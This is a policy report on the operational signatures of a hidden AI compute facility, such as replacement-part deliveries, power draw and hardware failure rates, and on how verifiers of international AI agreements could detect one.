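# Operational signatures of a secret AI compute facility

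## What is a hidden compute facility, and which traces continue after it is built?

A hidden compute facility is an AI data center that its owner, a state or a company, has not declared to the governments or inspectors entitled to know about it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, call such sites "dark compute".

Finding a hidden compute facility usually means finding its building, from satellite pictures or planning permits. But running an AI cluster also leaves traces for as long as the machines operate. Technicians replace broken parts, trucks bring fuel, and the facility gives off heat. A signature is an observable trace that makes the presence of a facility more likely, and the signatures of running a cluster differ from those of building it.

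### What an AI cluster consists of

An AI compute facility runs on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies. The servers sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites, says in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a typical non-AI rack uses about 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators and uses more than 100 kilowatts.

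Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that work in step on one calculation and constantly exchange results over an internal network of switches and cable. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes a design that uses 98,304 optical transceivers (small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light and back) just for the links between the accelerators and the first layer of switches. The cheaper transceivers reach only about 50 meters, which is one reason the machines are placed close together. Because the accelerators work in step, one fault can halt the whole run, so operators keep spare servers switched on and spare components on site.

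Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to water. Chillers or evaporative cooling towers outside the building release that heat to the air. Electricity comes through a substation, sometimes from gas turbines on the site, and rows of diesel generators provide backup power during outages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation to distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images.

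### Why a verifier would search for one

States that agree to limit AI development will want to know whether the others are complying. In this report, a verifier is the state or international body that tries to find undeclared facilities. Verifiers concentrate on hardware because it is bulky and frontier AI requires it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes both points and adds that the computing resources used for training have doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

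Inspecting declared sites is only part of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that no undeclared computing exists. The second part includes showing that nobody has a hidden data center.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements and their verification. Six list satellite surveillance as a way to find hidden capacity, five list monitoring of electricity use, and two list no way to find it. The strictest proposal would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

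Some specialists doubt that searching for buildings is the right approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the few factories that can make them, though it supports both kinds of monitoring. Facilities can be hard to find because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and a site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The case for chip tracking is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for those already sold, whose whereabouts outsiders know only in part. For a single large site, searching for the facility remains the check on any chips that tracking has missed.

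Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral means of observation, which need no consent from the state under scrutiny, from cooperative ones. Satellites, the main unilateral tool, carry ordinary cameras, thermal cameras, and radar that works through cloud. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. The four it missed were all smaller. That is one open study, and it provides little evidence about sites whose owners are trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Satellite images can also be used to check owners' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale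 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that imagery of two openly announced sites, in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates, did not match the companies' accounts.

Suppliers' records, kept by the firms that sell the site its electricity, parts, fuel or network connections, can reveal a lot about it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings along its power lines to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall puts each of those sites at 20 to 40 kilowatts, and a large AI cluster draws thousands of times as much. But BC Hydro was reading its own meters, whereas a foreign verifier would depend on records from a government that may be hiding the site.

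Intercepted communications can reveal staff and contractors, or the site's own traffic. Human sources include recruited agents, employees who come forward, and staff interviewed by a treaty body. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Inspectors can count the chips on site if they know where the facility is and have the right to enter. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) expect no single method to suffice and propose combining several so that they cover each other's gaps.

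### The reference facility

The size of a trace depends on the size of the site, so this report uses a reference facility as its example. It has 100,000 H100 chips, draws about 150 megawatts and runs for five years.

Nvidia rates its eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers would need about 128 megawatts. Patel and Nishball get the same amount per chip by adding 700 watts for the accelerator and 575 for the rest of the server. They then add about 10 percent for storage, switches and other computers. They published a total of roughly 150 megawatts, although their numbers add up to something closer to 140. The lower estimate, near 130 megawatts, therefore covers only the servers, while the higher one covers all the computing equipment.

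Neither includes cooling, and both assume equipment runs at its full rating. Adding cooling raises the figure, while allowing for actual server use lowers it. Parshall estimates that servers draw about 80 percent of their rating, or 1 kilowatt per chip, and that cooling adds 30 to 110 percent. The reference facility would therefore draw between 130 and 210 megawatts at the meter, or 160 with Parshall's middle value of 60 percent for cooling. Epoch AI multiplies the accelerator's own rating by 2.5 to cover everything on a site, which gives 175 megawatts of capacity, and finds that sites draw on average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. As a rough check against a working site, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the company's first cluster in Memphis at about 230,000 accelerators, most of them H100s or the closely related H200, and about 300 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts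 per accelerator. It is therefore reasonable to use 150 megawatts both for the computing equipment at full rating and for the average draw of the whole site, though a hot climate or poor cooling could push the total well above that.

Such a site would matter to any of the proposed agreements. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s could train a model with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The four proposals that limit training set the ceiling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and the reference facility would exceed the highest of these in under six months.

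Analysts count in H100-equivalents because few operators would now fill a new site with H100s. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI calculates a site's total by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit number formats. Nvidia's later B200 server also holds eight chips but counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, according to Parshall, and is rated at 14.3 kilowatts. Matching the reference facility's capacity with B200s would take about 44,000 chips in 5,600 servers, with a combined rating of 79 megawatts, compared with 128 megawatts for H100 servers. With the liquid-cooled GB200, the combined rating would be about 66 megawatts.

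Fewer servers need fewer repairs, and using less power leaves less heat to remove, so almost every trace of running the site shrinks. An example built on H100s therefore makes detection look somewhat easier than it would be with newer hardware. Newer hardware does not always save power, though. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis needs about 0.85 kilowatts of power for computing per H100-equivalent, while Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, needs nearly 1.3. The most efficient designs also need liquid cooling, whose specialized equipment may attract attention.

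The reference facility is modest by the standards of late 2026. It has about an eleventh of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known site by capacity, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents. It has about a seventh of the power of New Carlisle, which Epoch AI lists as the largest by power, with 1,037 megawatts for the computers alone. In mid-2024 it would have been among the largest sites, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has since doubled every seven months. It also puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2, which makes it slightly smaller than the reference facility.

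### Construction and operation

The construction phase, from site clearance to the installation of the computers, is short and conspicuous. xAI finished its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, and Epoch AI puts the whole build at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years. Epoch AI counted around 3,000 workers at Abilene in July 2025. Free satellite images show the cleared ground and then the roofs, and sharper commercial images show the chillers.

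The operational phase begins when the computers are switched on and includes repairs and later upgrades. It lasts five years for the reference facility, fifteen times as long as that Memphis build took.

Chillers, generators and the substation are installed during construction and stay visible for years. They still count as construction traces because an idle site would show them too. Warm air rising from the chillers, a fuel delivery or a change of shift shows that the site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish this.

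At xAI's first Memphis cluster, an operational trace revealed activity the company had not disclosed. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that flights commissioned by civil-society groups showed xAI running gas turbines without permits before the site had its full grid connection. A separate satellite analysis found that peak pollution nearby had risen by 79 percent. These observers knew where to look because the site's location was public, whereas a verifier searching for a hidden facility would have to find it first.

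### Look-alikes

A look-alike is an innocent site or activity that leaves the same trace as a hidden facility. A delivery van at a gate has millions of look-alikes, so a verifier learns almost nothing from seeing one. A steady draw of 150 megawatts is more informative because it has few. The United States has about 20 million commercial and 1 million industrial electricity meters, but Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites that average 150 megawatts or more, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining, steel and metal smelting.

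That count leaves out declared data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which most closely resemble a hidden AI facility. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that 110 to 225 data centers worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of capacity, and the number has surely grown since. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official US count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, the largest with a capacity of 500 megawatts. Both kinds of site hold racks of computers that run day and night and give off heat, and data centers also buy many of the same parts as AI clusters. A verifier can rule these sites out only by knowing what each one is, so a good register of ordinary sites is as useful as a better camera.

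| Operational trace | What produces it | Who could observe it | Typical look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Technicians, engineers and guards working in shifts | Human sources; intercepted communications; inspectors | Factories, power stations, military bases |
| Vehicles | Commuting, deliveries, removal of waste | Satellites, through repeated images; human sources nearby | Warehouses, factories |
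| Replacement parts | Failed accelerators, transceivers, fans and power supplies | Suppliers' and customs records; human sources; inspectors | Declared data centers, equipment resellers |
| Fluids, fuel and electricity | Cooling, backup generators, the computers themselves | Suppliers' and utilities' records; satellites, for tankers and vapor plumes | Refineries, chemical works, smelters |
| Data links | Fiber-optic lines and the traffic on them | Telecom firms' records; intercepted communications | Ordinary data centers, telephone exchanges |
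| Heat and noise | Chillers, fans, generators | Satellites with thermal cameras, for heat; human sources nearby and inspectors, for both | Smelters, power stations, cryptocurrency mines |

The first three traces in the table all increase with the hardware failure rate, because a broken server needs a part, a person to fit it and a vehicle to bring one or both.

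## How often does the hardware in a large AI cluster fail?

A training run on a cluster the size of the reference facility stops dozens of times a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's production data that a run on 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes) fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. Most failures leave no part beyond repair, so the site needs far fewer replacement parts for them than the roughly 29,000 a year it would need if every failure used one up.

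### From an interruption to a delivery

An interruption is any event that stops a training run. Interruptions often happen without a hardware failure. Software bugs cause them, and *TrainMover* (2024) also counts driver updates and security patches.

Some hardware faults disappear when the operator restarts the job. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls a failure "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same machines without a reset, a repair or a new part. A typical case is an error in one region of a chip's memory. The software retires that region, the job crashes, and the chip can then be used again. According to figures cited in the paper, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs by restarting on the same hardware, while a study of a 256-GPU cluster put the share at 73 percent.

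The procedure for handling faults probably explains part of that gap. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that first removes any machine its checks flag, and tries a plain restart only when further tests find nothing wrong. Some of the removed machines might have worked after a restart.

Other faults need a technician but no new part. Teague and colleagues mention unplugging a transceiver and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fiber-optic cable.

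A hardware failure leads to a delivery only if the operator must replace the part, and the delivery comes either immediately or when spares run low. The annual replacement rate is the share of installed parts that the operator must replace in a year.

Operators' logs usually record that a machine left the job, but not whether it was replaced. In one ByteDance case, a job froze and the system removed six machines at once to resume training. After several days of stress tests, engineers found defective chips in two of the six.

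### Meta's Llama 3 run

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or about one every four hours. Wan and colleagues cite the run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval matches all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

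The table compares the causes of failure in Meta's earlier job with those in a later one that Salpekar and colleagues describe. High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so when it fails permanently, the whole accelerator has to be replaced.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 run (16,384 GPUs) | Later job (about 32,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 | 50 |
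| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Device on the server's internal PCIe connection | not listed | 122 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 42 |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 61 |
| Silent data corruption or numerical errors | 6 | 37 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 30 |
| All others | 62 | 97 |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

The counts of unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 paper add up to 419, but one of the percentages is wrong. The paper attributes 30.1 percent of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The other percentages match their counts, and the printed column adds up to only 95 percent, so the mistake is almost certainly in that entry. It also affects the total for all GPU problems, which is printed as 58.7 percent but is 64 percent based on the counts (268 out of 419).

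To turn a count into a yearly rate, divide it by the number of accelerators and scale the period up to 365 days:

148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 6.1 percent a year

Adding the 72 memory faults brings the total to 220 and the rate to 9.1 percent. Including the four smaller GPU categories (on-chip memory, the chip's control processor, data corruption and heat problems) raises the rate to 11 percent.

These rates are upper bounds on how many chips Meta replaced because of faults during the run. Some of the faulty chips would have worked again after a restart or reset. Others may have caused several interruptions each. In the later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. The bounds do not cover chips that Meta rejected in testing before the run or removed between runs, because those chips caused no interruptions.

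### Newer fleets

The later Meta job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. At the lower rate, with eight GPUs per server, its 678 interruptions would have occurred over about 72 days. The annual number of processor and memory faults would then equal 3.2 percent of the number of GPUs, about a third of the Llama 3 figure.

Nearly all of the improvement is in processor faults, which fell from 6.1 to 0.8 percent a year, while memory faults fell only from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific failure modes and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The isolation makes the lower figure harder to interpret, because a chip that engineers remove before it stops a run may still need replacing. Some of the 122 PCIe faults also involved GPUs, and if all of them did, the rate would be 5.1 percent.

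At a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the reference facility's 12,500 servers would have one interruption every 50 minutes. The estimate of one every 18 minutes therefore implies nearly three times as many interruptions per server at the larger scale. A range of roughly 30 to 80 interruptions a day covers both rates.

Neither Meta record includes the number of chips replaced, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) records the chips that operators replaced in Delta, a small supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The paper covers Delta's H100s and older A100s, and also records the memory errors that the chips' built-in correction could not fix.

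| Source | Accelerators and period | What the operators counted | Yearly rate per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 220 interruptions from processor and memory faults | 9.1% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs, about 72 days | 205 interruptions from processor and memory faults | 3.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s, 146 days | 24 uncorrectable memory errors | 9.9% |
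| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s, 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s, 895 days | 34 uncorrectable memory errors | 3.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s, 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.4% |

Delta's operators replaced one H100 for every twelve uncorrectable memory errors. The chips carry spare rows of memory, and a reset replaces the bad row with a spare. This and similar mechanisms dealt with 92 percent of the H100 errors. In one incident, a server needed no new part but was still out of service for 19 hours while the operators let its other work finish and then reset it.

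Delta's replacement rates are the only direct ones here, and they are based on just six replaced chips. With only two H100 replacements in 146 days, the true rate for its H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year. Delta's chips are also used less heavily than those in a training cluster. Its H100s were busy 41 percent of the time on average, and about three quarters of all jobs used a single GPU.

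ByteDance has published much larger numbers, but they can't be used to calculate a hardware failure rate. Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents in three months, from 778,135 jobs across the company's whole training platform, but their paper does not give the platform's size. Only 188 of the incidents were GPU memory errors and 76 were unavailable GPUs, together half a percent of the total. Nearly 20,000 were errors in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which can come from either code or hardware. When the company traced 62 illegal memory accesses in its large jobs, it blamed users' code for 41 and infrastructure for 21. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts ByteDance's 38,236 explicit failures next to a single job on 9,600 GPUs, which could mislead readers into thinking that every GPU failed four times in three months.

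Downtime figures reflect both how often servers fail and how long repairs take. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, observed for 160 days, an average of 3.83 percent of the eight-GPU servers were faulty at any given moment. That average could result from each server failing once a year and taking two weeks to repair, or failing seven times a year and taking two days each time. At the reference facility, the same share would mean about 480 servers out of service at once. This helps in estimating how many spares the facility needs, but is little help in estimating how many chips are beyond repair.

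*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting eight-GPU servers and each failure disabled one accelerator, between 3 and 7.5 percent of accelerators would fail each year.

The companies surely have better figures. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a month-long trial of software that predicts GPU failures on more than 10,000 production GPUs. It reports how many of the warnings were correct but not how many failures the software missed, because the total number of failures is confidential. A verifier with access to warranty claims or a manufacturer's repair records could improve on every estimate here.

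### Early failures and ageing

Clusters fail more often when they are new. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting recurring faults such as memory errors. A few defective chips produced over 90 percent of the more than 38,000 uncontained memory errors on Delta's A100s, most of them while the operators were still testing the machine. Delta's replacement counts begin after testing, so they leave out the worst period.

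Clusters built on a new type of accelerator are less reliable in their early months. *SIGMA* (2025) covers a platform of about 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators, which its developers call "early-life hardware", from March to August 2025. The time between failures of large jobs rose substantially over those months. Server repair time depended mainly on when an outside service could deal with the accelerators. This is the nearest public evidence of what an owner who has to rely on chips less mature than Nvidia's could expect, but it does not include a replacement rate.

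Even in a settled cluster, faults are concentrated in a few machines, which Meta's engineers call lemon nodes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that they found 40 such servers in two clusters, 1.2 percent of one and 1.7 percent of the other. After the engineers dealt with these servers, the failure rate of large jobs dropped from 14 to 4 percent. The root causes included network adapters, power supplies and optical parts as well as GPUs.

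The reference facility runs for five years, but the H100 records above cover only two to five months. The longest record of ageing comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study in which those GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average, and derives a failure rate of about 30 percent a year.

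Titan, however, is a poor guide to normal wear. Its operators had to replace GPUs in large groups, and *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025) lists manufacturer defects as one reason. The GPUs installed in 2017 to replace failing ones lasted considerably longer, which suggests that defects were at least as much to blame as age. An H100 cluster could also receive a defective batch, which would cause a burst of replacements well above any steady rate.

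Memory capacity also affects how often a chip fails. Delta's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as its A100s, mostly because they have 2.4 times as much memory. Newer accelerators have even more memory, so each may have more errors, but a site needs fewer of them for the same computing capacity.

### Optics, cables, power supplies and pumps

A cluster has about as many optical links as accelerators, or more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and switches failed in a month, or 0.7 percent a year. Meta's two jobs agree fairly well with this, with annual interruptions from switches and cables equal to 1.4 and 0.6 percent of the number of accelerators. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a well-known illustration that assumes a much higher failure rate. If each of these links lasted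 five years on average, 20 percent would fail each year, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would see its first failure within half an hour (five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes).

Many link failures don't require a new transceiver. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes faults that leave the optical unit in place from failures that require someone to replace or service it. It assumes a rate of 100 failures per billion hours, or 0.09 percent a year, for an array of the lasers used in short links. If that is realistic, lasers cause only a small share of link problems, and the rest come from other electronics, connectors, dirt and software. Technicians can fix some of these problems on the spot.

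Interruption counts are much less useful for estimating how often power supplies fail. Meta recorded three interruptions from power supplies in the Llama 3 run, equivalent to 1 percent of its servers a year. But servers usually have more power supplies and fans than they need, so one can fail without stopping the job or appearing in the count. The true replacement rate for these parts is probably higher, but training logs cannot show by how much.

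A whole class of parts can suddenly become less reliable, as happened with solid-state drives. Interruptions from these drives rose from the equivalent of 1 percent of servers a year in the Llama 3 run to nearly 4 percent in the later job. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of drive failures to a firmware bug that left the drives unable to write data.

Meta does not list pumps as a cause of interruptions in either job, and it attributes only two of the later job's 678 interruptions to cooling. These figures are little help in estimating cooling failures in the liquid-cooled racks that now dominate new sites, where a leak or a failed pump can affect dozens of accelerators at once.

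### Project Natick

In Project Natick, Microsoft sank a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, in June 2018 and raised it in July 2020. Nobody could enter it for repairs. Teague and colleagues report that less than 1 percent of the servers failed in those two years, about one eighth of the rate in comparable data centers on land. Microsoft attributed the lower rate to filling the capsule with dry nitrogen, which left no oxygen or moisture to corrode the parts, and to having no people inside to bump into equipment or pull out the wrong cable. The trial changed both conditions together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

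The Natick result is only weak evidence that an AI cluster could run with far fewer repairs than usual. Less than 1 percent of 864 servers is at most eight, so the comparison with land rests on very few failures. The capsule also had no GPUs, and it drew 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server, while an eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10,200 watts. Heat, high-bandwidth memory and optical links cause much of the hardware trouble in AI clusters, and Natick's servers had little or none of these. Teague and colleagues add that a less corrosive atmosphere does not reduce optical failures, which they consider arguably the most severe reliability problem in a large training cluster.

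Natick's failed servers also stayed switched off until the capsule surfaced, and other servers took over their work. Some sites could accept the same gradual loss of capacity. They would then receive fewer replacement parts than the number that failed.

### Three annual replacement rates for accelerators

The evidence supports a low rate of 1 percent a year, a middle rate of 3 percent and a high rate of 9 percent. Each percentage point equals 1,000 chips a year at the reference facility.

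The low rate of 1 percent is based on the 0.8 percent rate for Delta's H100s, rounded up to allow slightly for the heavier load in a training cluster. A well-run site with mature chips, careful testing and staff who reset a chip before discarding it might achieve this.

The middle rate is based on the later Meta job, where processor and memory faults occurred at a rate of 3.2 percent a year. Some of those faults needed no new chip, which would make the true replacement rate lower. But the count omits chips that Meta had already isolated and GPU faults listed under PCIe, which would make the true rate higher. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether these errors cancel out, and the middle rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is also the highest rate that Delta's two H100 replacements can plausibly support, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

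The high rate of 9 percent counts every processor and memory fault in the Llama 3 run as a lost accelerator. Meta cannot have replaced that many chips because of those faults, and a later Meta job had a much lower failure rate. The high rate is still useful for an owner with immature chips, poor cooling or no access to the manufacturer's repair service, who might have to discard accelerators that Meta could save. It also leaves some room for ageing in the fourth and fifth years.

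All three rates are steady averages over five years. Failures would be more frequent in the first months, and a defective batch like Titan's could push them above even the high rate for a time. The rates are based on replacement counts from only A100s and H100s, so they are less reliable for a site built with Nvidia's 72-chip racks or with Chinese accelerators.

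## How many replacement accelerators and spare parts would have to be delivered?

At the middle replacement rate of 3 percent a year, the reference facility would need 3,000 new accelerators a year, or about 58 a week. The low rate of 1 percent gives 1,000 a year, or 19 a week, and the high rate of 9 percent gives 9,000, or 173 a week. Fifty-eight boxed accelerators weigh about 300 kilograms and fit in a van.

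### Weight, pallets and trucks

The weight of the deliveries depends mostly on which parts technicians replace. In Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server, each accelerator is a module that plugs into a shared board. A technician can replace one module, but an operator without the tools or training may replace the whole board, or send the server away for repair and install another. In the GB200 version of the NVL72 rack, two accelerators share a board with a CPU, so one failure means removing at least two accelerators.

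An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, or 170 in its packaging. A boxed module with its heat sink weighs perhaps 5 kilograms, and a boxed board of eight modules perhaps 50. If a pallet holds 100 modules, eight boards or one server, and a large truck holds 26 pallets, the deliveries would be as follows.

| What arrives for each failed accelerator | Low rate (1%) | Middle rate (3%) | High rate (9%) |
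|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 0.1 tonnes a week; 0.4 truckloads a year | 0.3 tonnes a week; 1.2 truckloads a year | 0.9 tonnes a week; 3.5 truckloads a year |
| One board of eight | 1.0 tonnes a week; 5 truckloads a year | 2.9 tonnes a week; 14 truckloads a year | 8.6 tonnes a week; 43 truckloads a year |
| One whole server | 3.3 tonnes a week; 38 truckloads a year | 9.8 tonnes a week; 115 truckloads a year | 29 tonnes a week; 346 truckloads a year |

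Only the case in the bottom right corner of the table, which combines the highest failure rate with the most wasteful repair method, would be noticeable at the gate, at nearly one full truck a day. The owner would also send out as many servers as came in, most of them with seven working accelerators. A site that replaces modules at the middle failure rate receives 15 tonnes of accelerators a year, compared with about 2,100 tonnes for the original 12,500 servers in their packaging, which filled about 480 trucks.

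The other electronic parts add little to the deliveries. Each H100 server has six power supplies and ten solid-state drives, so the site has 75,000 power supplies and 125,000 drives. A complete network for 100,000 accelerators might have 200,000 optical links with a transceiver at each end.

| Part | Assumed replacements a year | Number a week | Weight a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator modules | 3% | 58 | 290 kg |
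| Power supplies | 2% | 29 | 115 kg |
| Solid-state drives | 2% | 48 | 25 kg |
| Transceivers | one for each of the 0.7% of links that fail | 27 | 5 kg |
| Fans, cables, memory, network cards and switches | rough allowance | – | 200 kg |

The total is a little over 600 kilograms a week, or two pallets. The rates for power supplies and drives are guesses, set well above the rate at which their failures interrupted Meta's jobs. The transceiver rate is based on Alibaba's link failures. If links lasted only five years on average, the site would need about 770 transceivers a week, but these would weigh only 150 kilograms. Even if every rate in the table were five times too low, one small truck a week could carry everything. Cooling fluids and generator fuel are much heavier.

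### If no parts arrive

An owner could also choose not to replace failed accelerators. If a share *r* of the working accelerators fails each year, the share left after five years is (1 − *r*)⁵.

| Annual rate | Accelerators working after five years | Computing lost over the five years | Servers with all eight accelerators working | Spares needed to avoid any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2.5% | 67% | 5,000 |
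| 3% | 86% | 7% | 30% | 15,000 |
| 9% | 62% | 20% | 2% | 45,000 |

Because failures build up gradually, the share of computing lost over the whole period is about half the share lost by the end. At the middle failure rate, a site that received no replacement accelerators would do 93 percent of the work of a fully maintained one.

The fourth column shows why such a site would still need technicians. Training software generally expects all eight accelerators in a server to work. If failures were spread evenly and nobody opened the machines, only 30 percent of the servers would still have all eight working after five years at the middle rate ((1 − 0.03)⁴⁰). Real failures cluster in a few bad servers, so the true share would be higher. Technicians can avoid most of the loss by moving working modules between servers to fill the gaps.

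These figures assume a steady failure rate. At a rate like the Titan supercomputer's, about 30 percent a year, only 17 percent of accelerators would still work after five years without replacements. Neither the owner nor a verifier estimating how long a site could last without supplies can rule out such a rate in advance.

The slow decline also limits what an agreement can achieve by cutting off new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a verifier tracks every new chip into a monitored site, it only has to search for hidden capacity once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. But existing hidden capacity would last for years. At the middle rate, a hidden site cut off from all supplies would lose 14 percent of its capacity in five years.

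### Spares bought at the start

If the owner bought several years' worth of spare parts in advance, the evidence of maintenance would be in the original purchase, and no later deliveries of spares would pass through the gate. To stay at full strength for five years at the middle rate, the owner would have to buy 115,000 accelerators instead of 100,000. The extra 15,000 modules would fill about 150 pallets, too few to make a data center look different from above.

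The absence of deliveries is therefore weak evidence that a site has no hidden facility. Suppose half of all hidden sites had stocked up in advance, and an observer recognized parts deliveries at half of the others. The observer would see no deliveries at 75 percent of hidden sites and at nearly all ordinary buildings. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hidden facility is present divided by its probability if one is not, would be about 0.75. If a verifier had put the odds of a hidden site at one to ten, seeing no deliveries would lower them to about one to thirteen.

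A stock of spare parts is less useful against unexpected failures. A defective batch or a firmware fault can use up a five-year supply of one part in a few months, and the owner then has to place an urgent order for many identical parts. Suppliers would notice that order more readily than small, regular ones.

### Returns, repairs and support

Accelerators are expensive, so most owners want failed ones repaired or replaced free of charge. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, says that Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years and that the company usually replaces defective chips. A warranty claim gives the manufacturer a serial number, a description of the fault and an address for the new part. The manufacturer can use the serial number to look up the original buyer. A site that claimed for every failure at the middle rate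 would make 9,000 claims in three years. A verifier with access to those claims could infer the size of the fleet and spot any mismatch between buyer and user.

An owner who obtained the chips illegally cannot make those claims. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, and about a dozen small firms there have taken over the work. One told the reporters that it repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a test room for 256 servers. Another handles up to 200 a month. At the middle failure rate, 250 of the reference facility's accelerators would fail each month, which is half of the first firm's capacity. At the high rate, 750 would fail, more than both firms could handle. A repair firm's staff would find it hard to overlook a customer that size, even if they never learned where the chips came from.

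Industry sources in the same article say an Nvidia accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean 20,000 to 50,000 repairs a year at the reference facility, far above even the high replacement rate. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the repair firms also count fan repairs and software tests, and mostly handle chips that have run hard with irregular maintenance. Still, the gap is a reason to expect more repair traffic from an owner without Nvidia's support than the replacement rates suggest.

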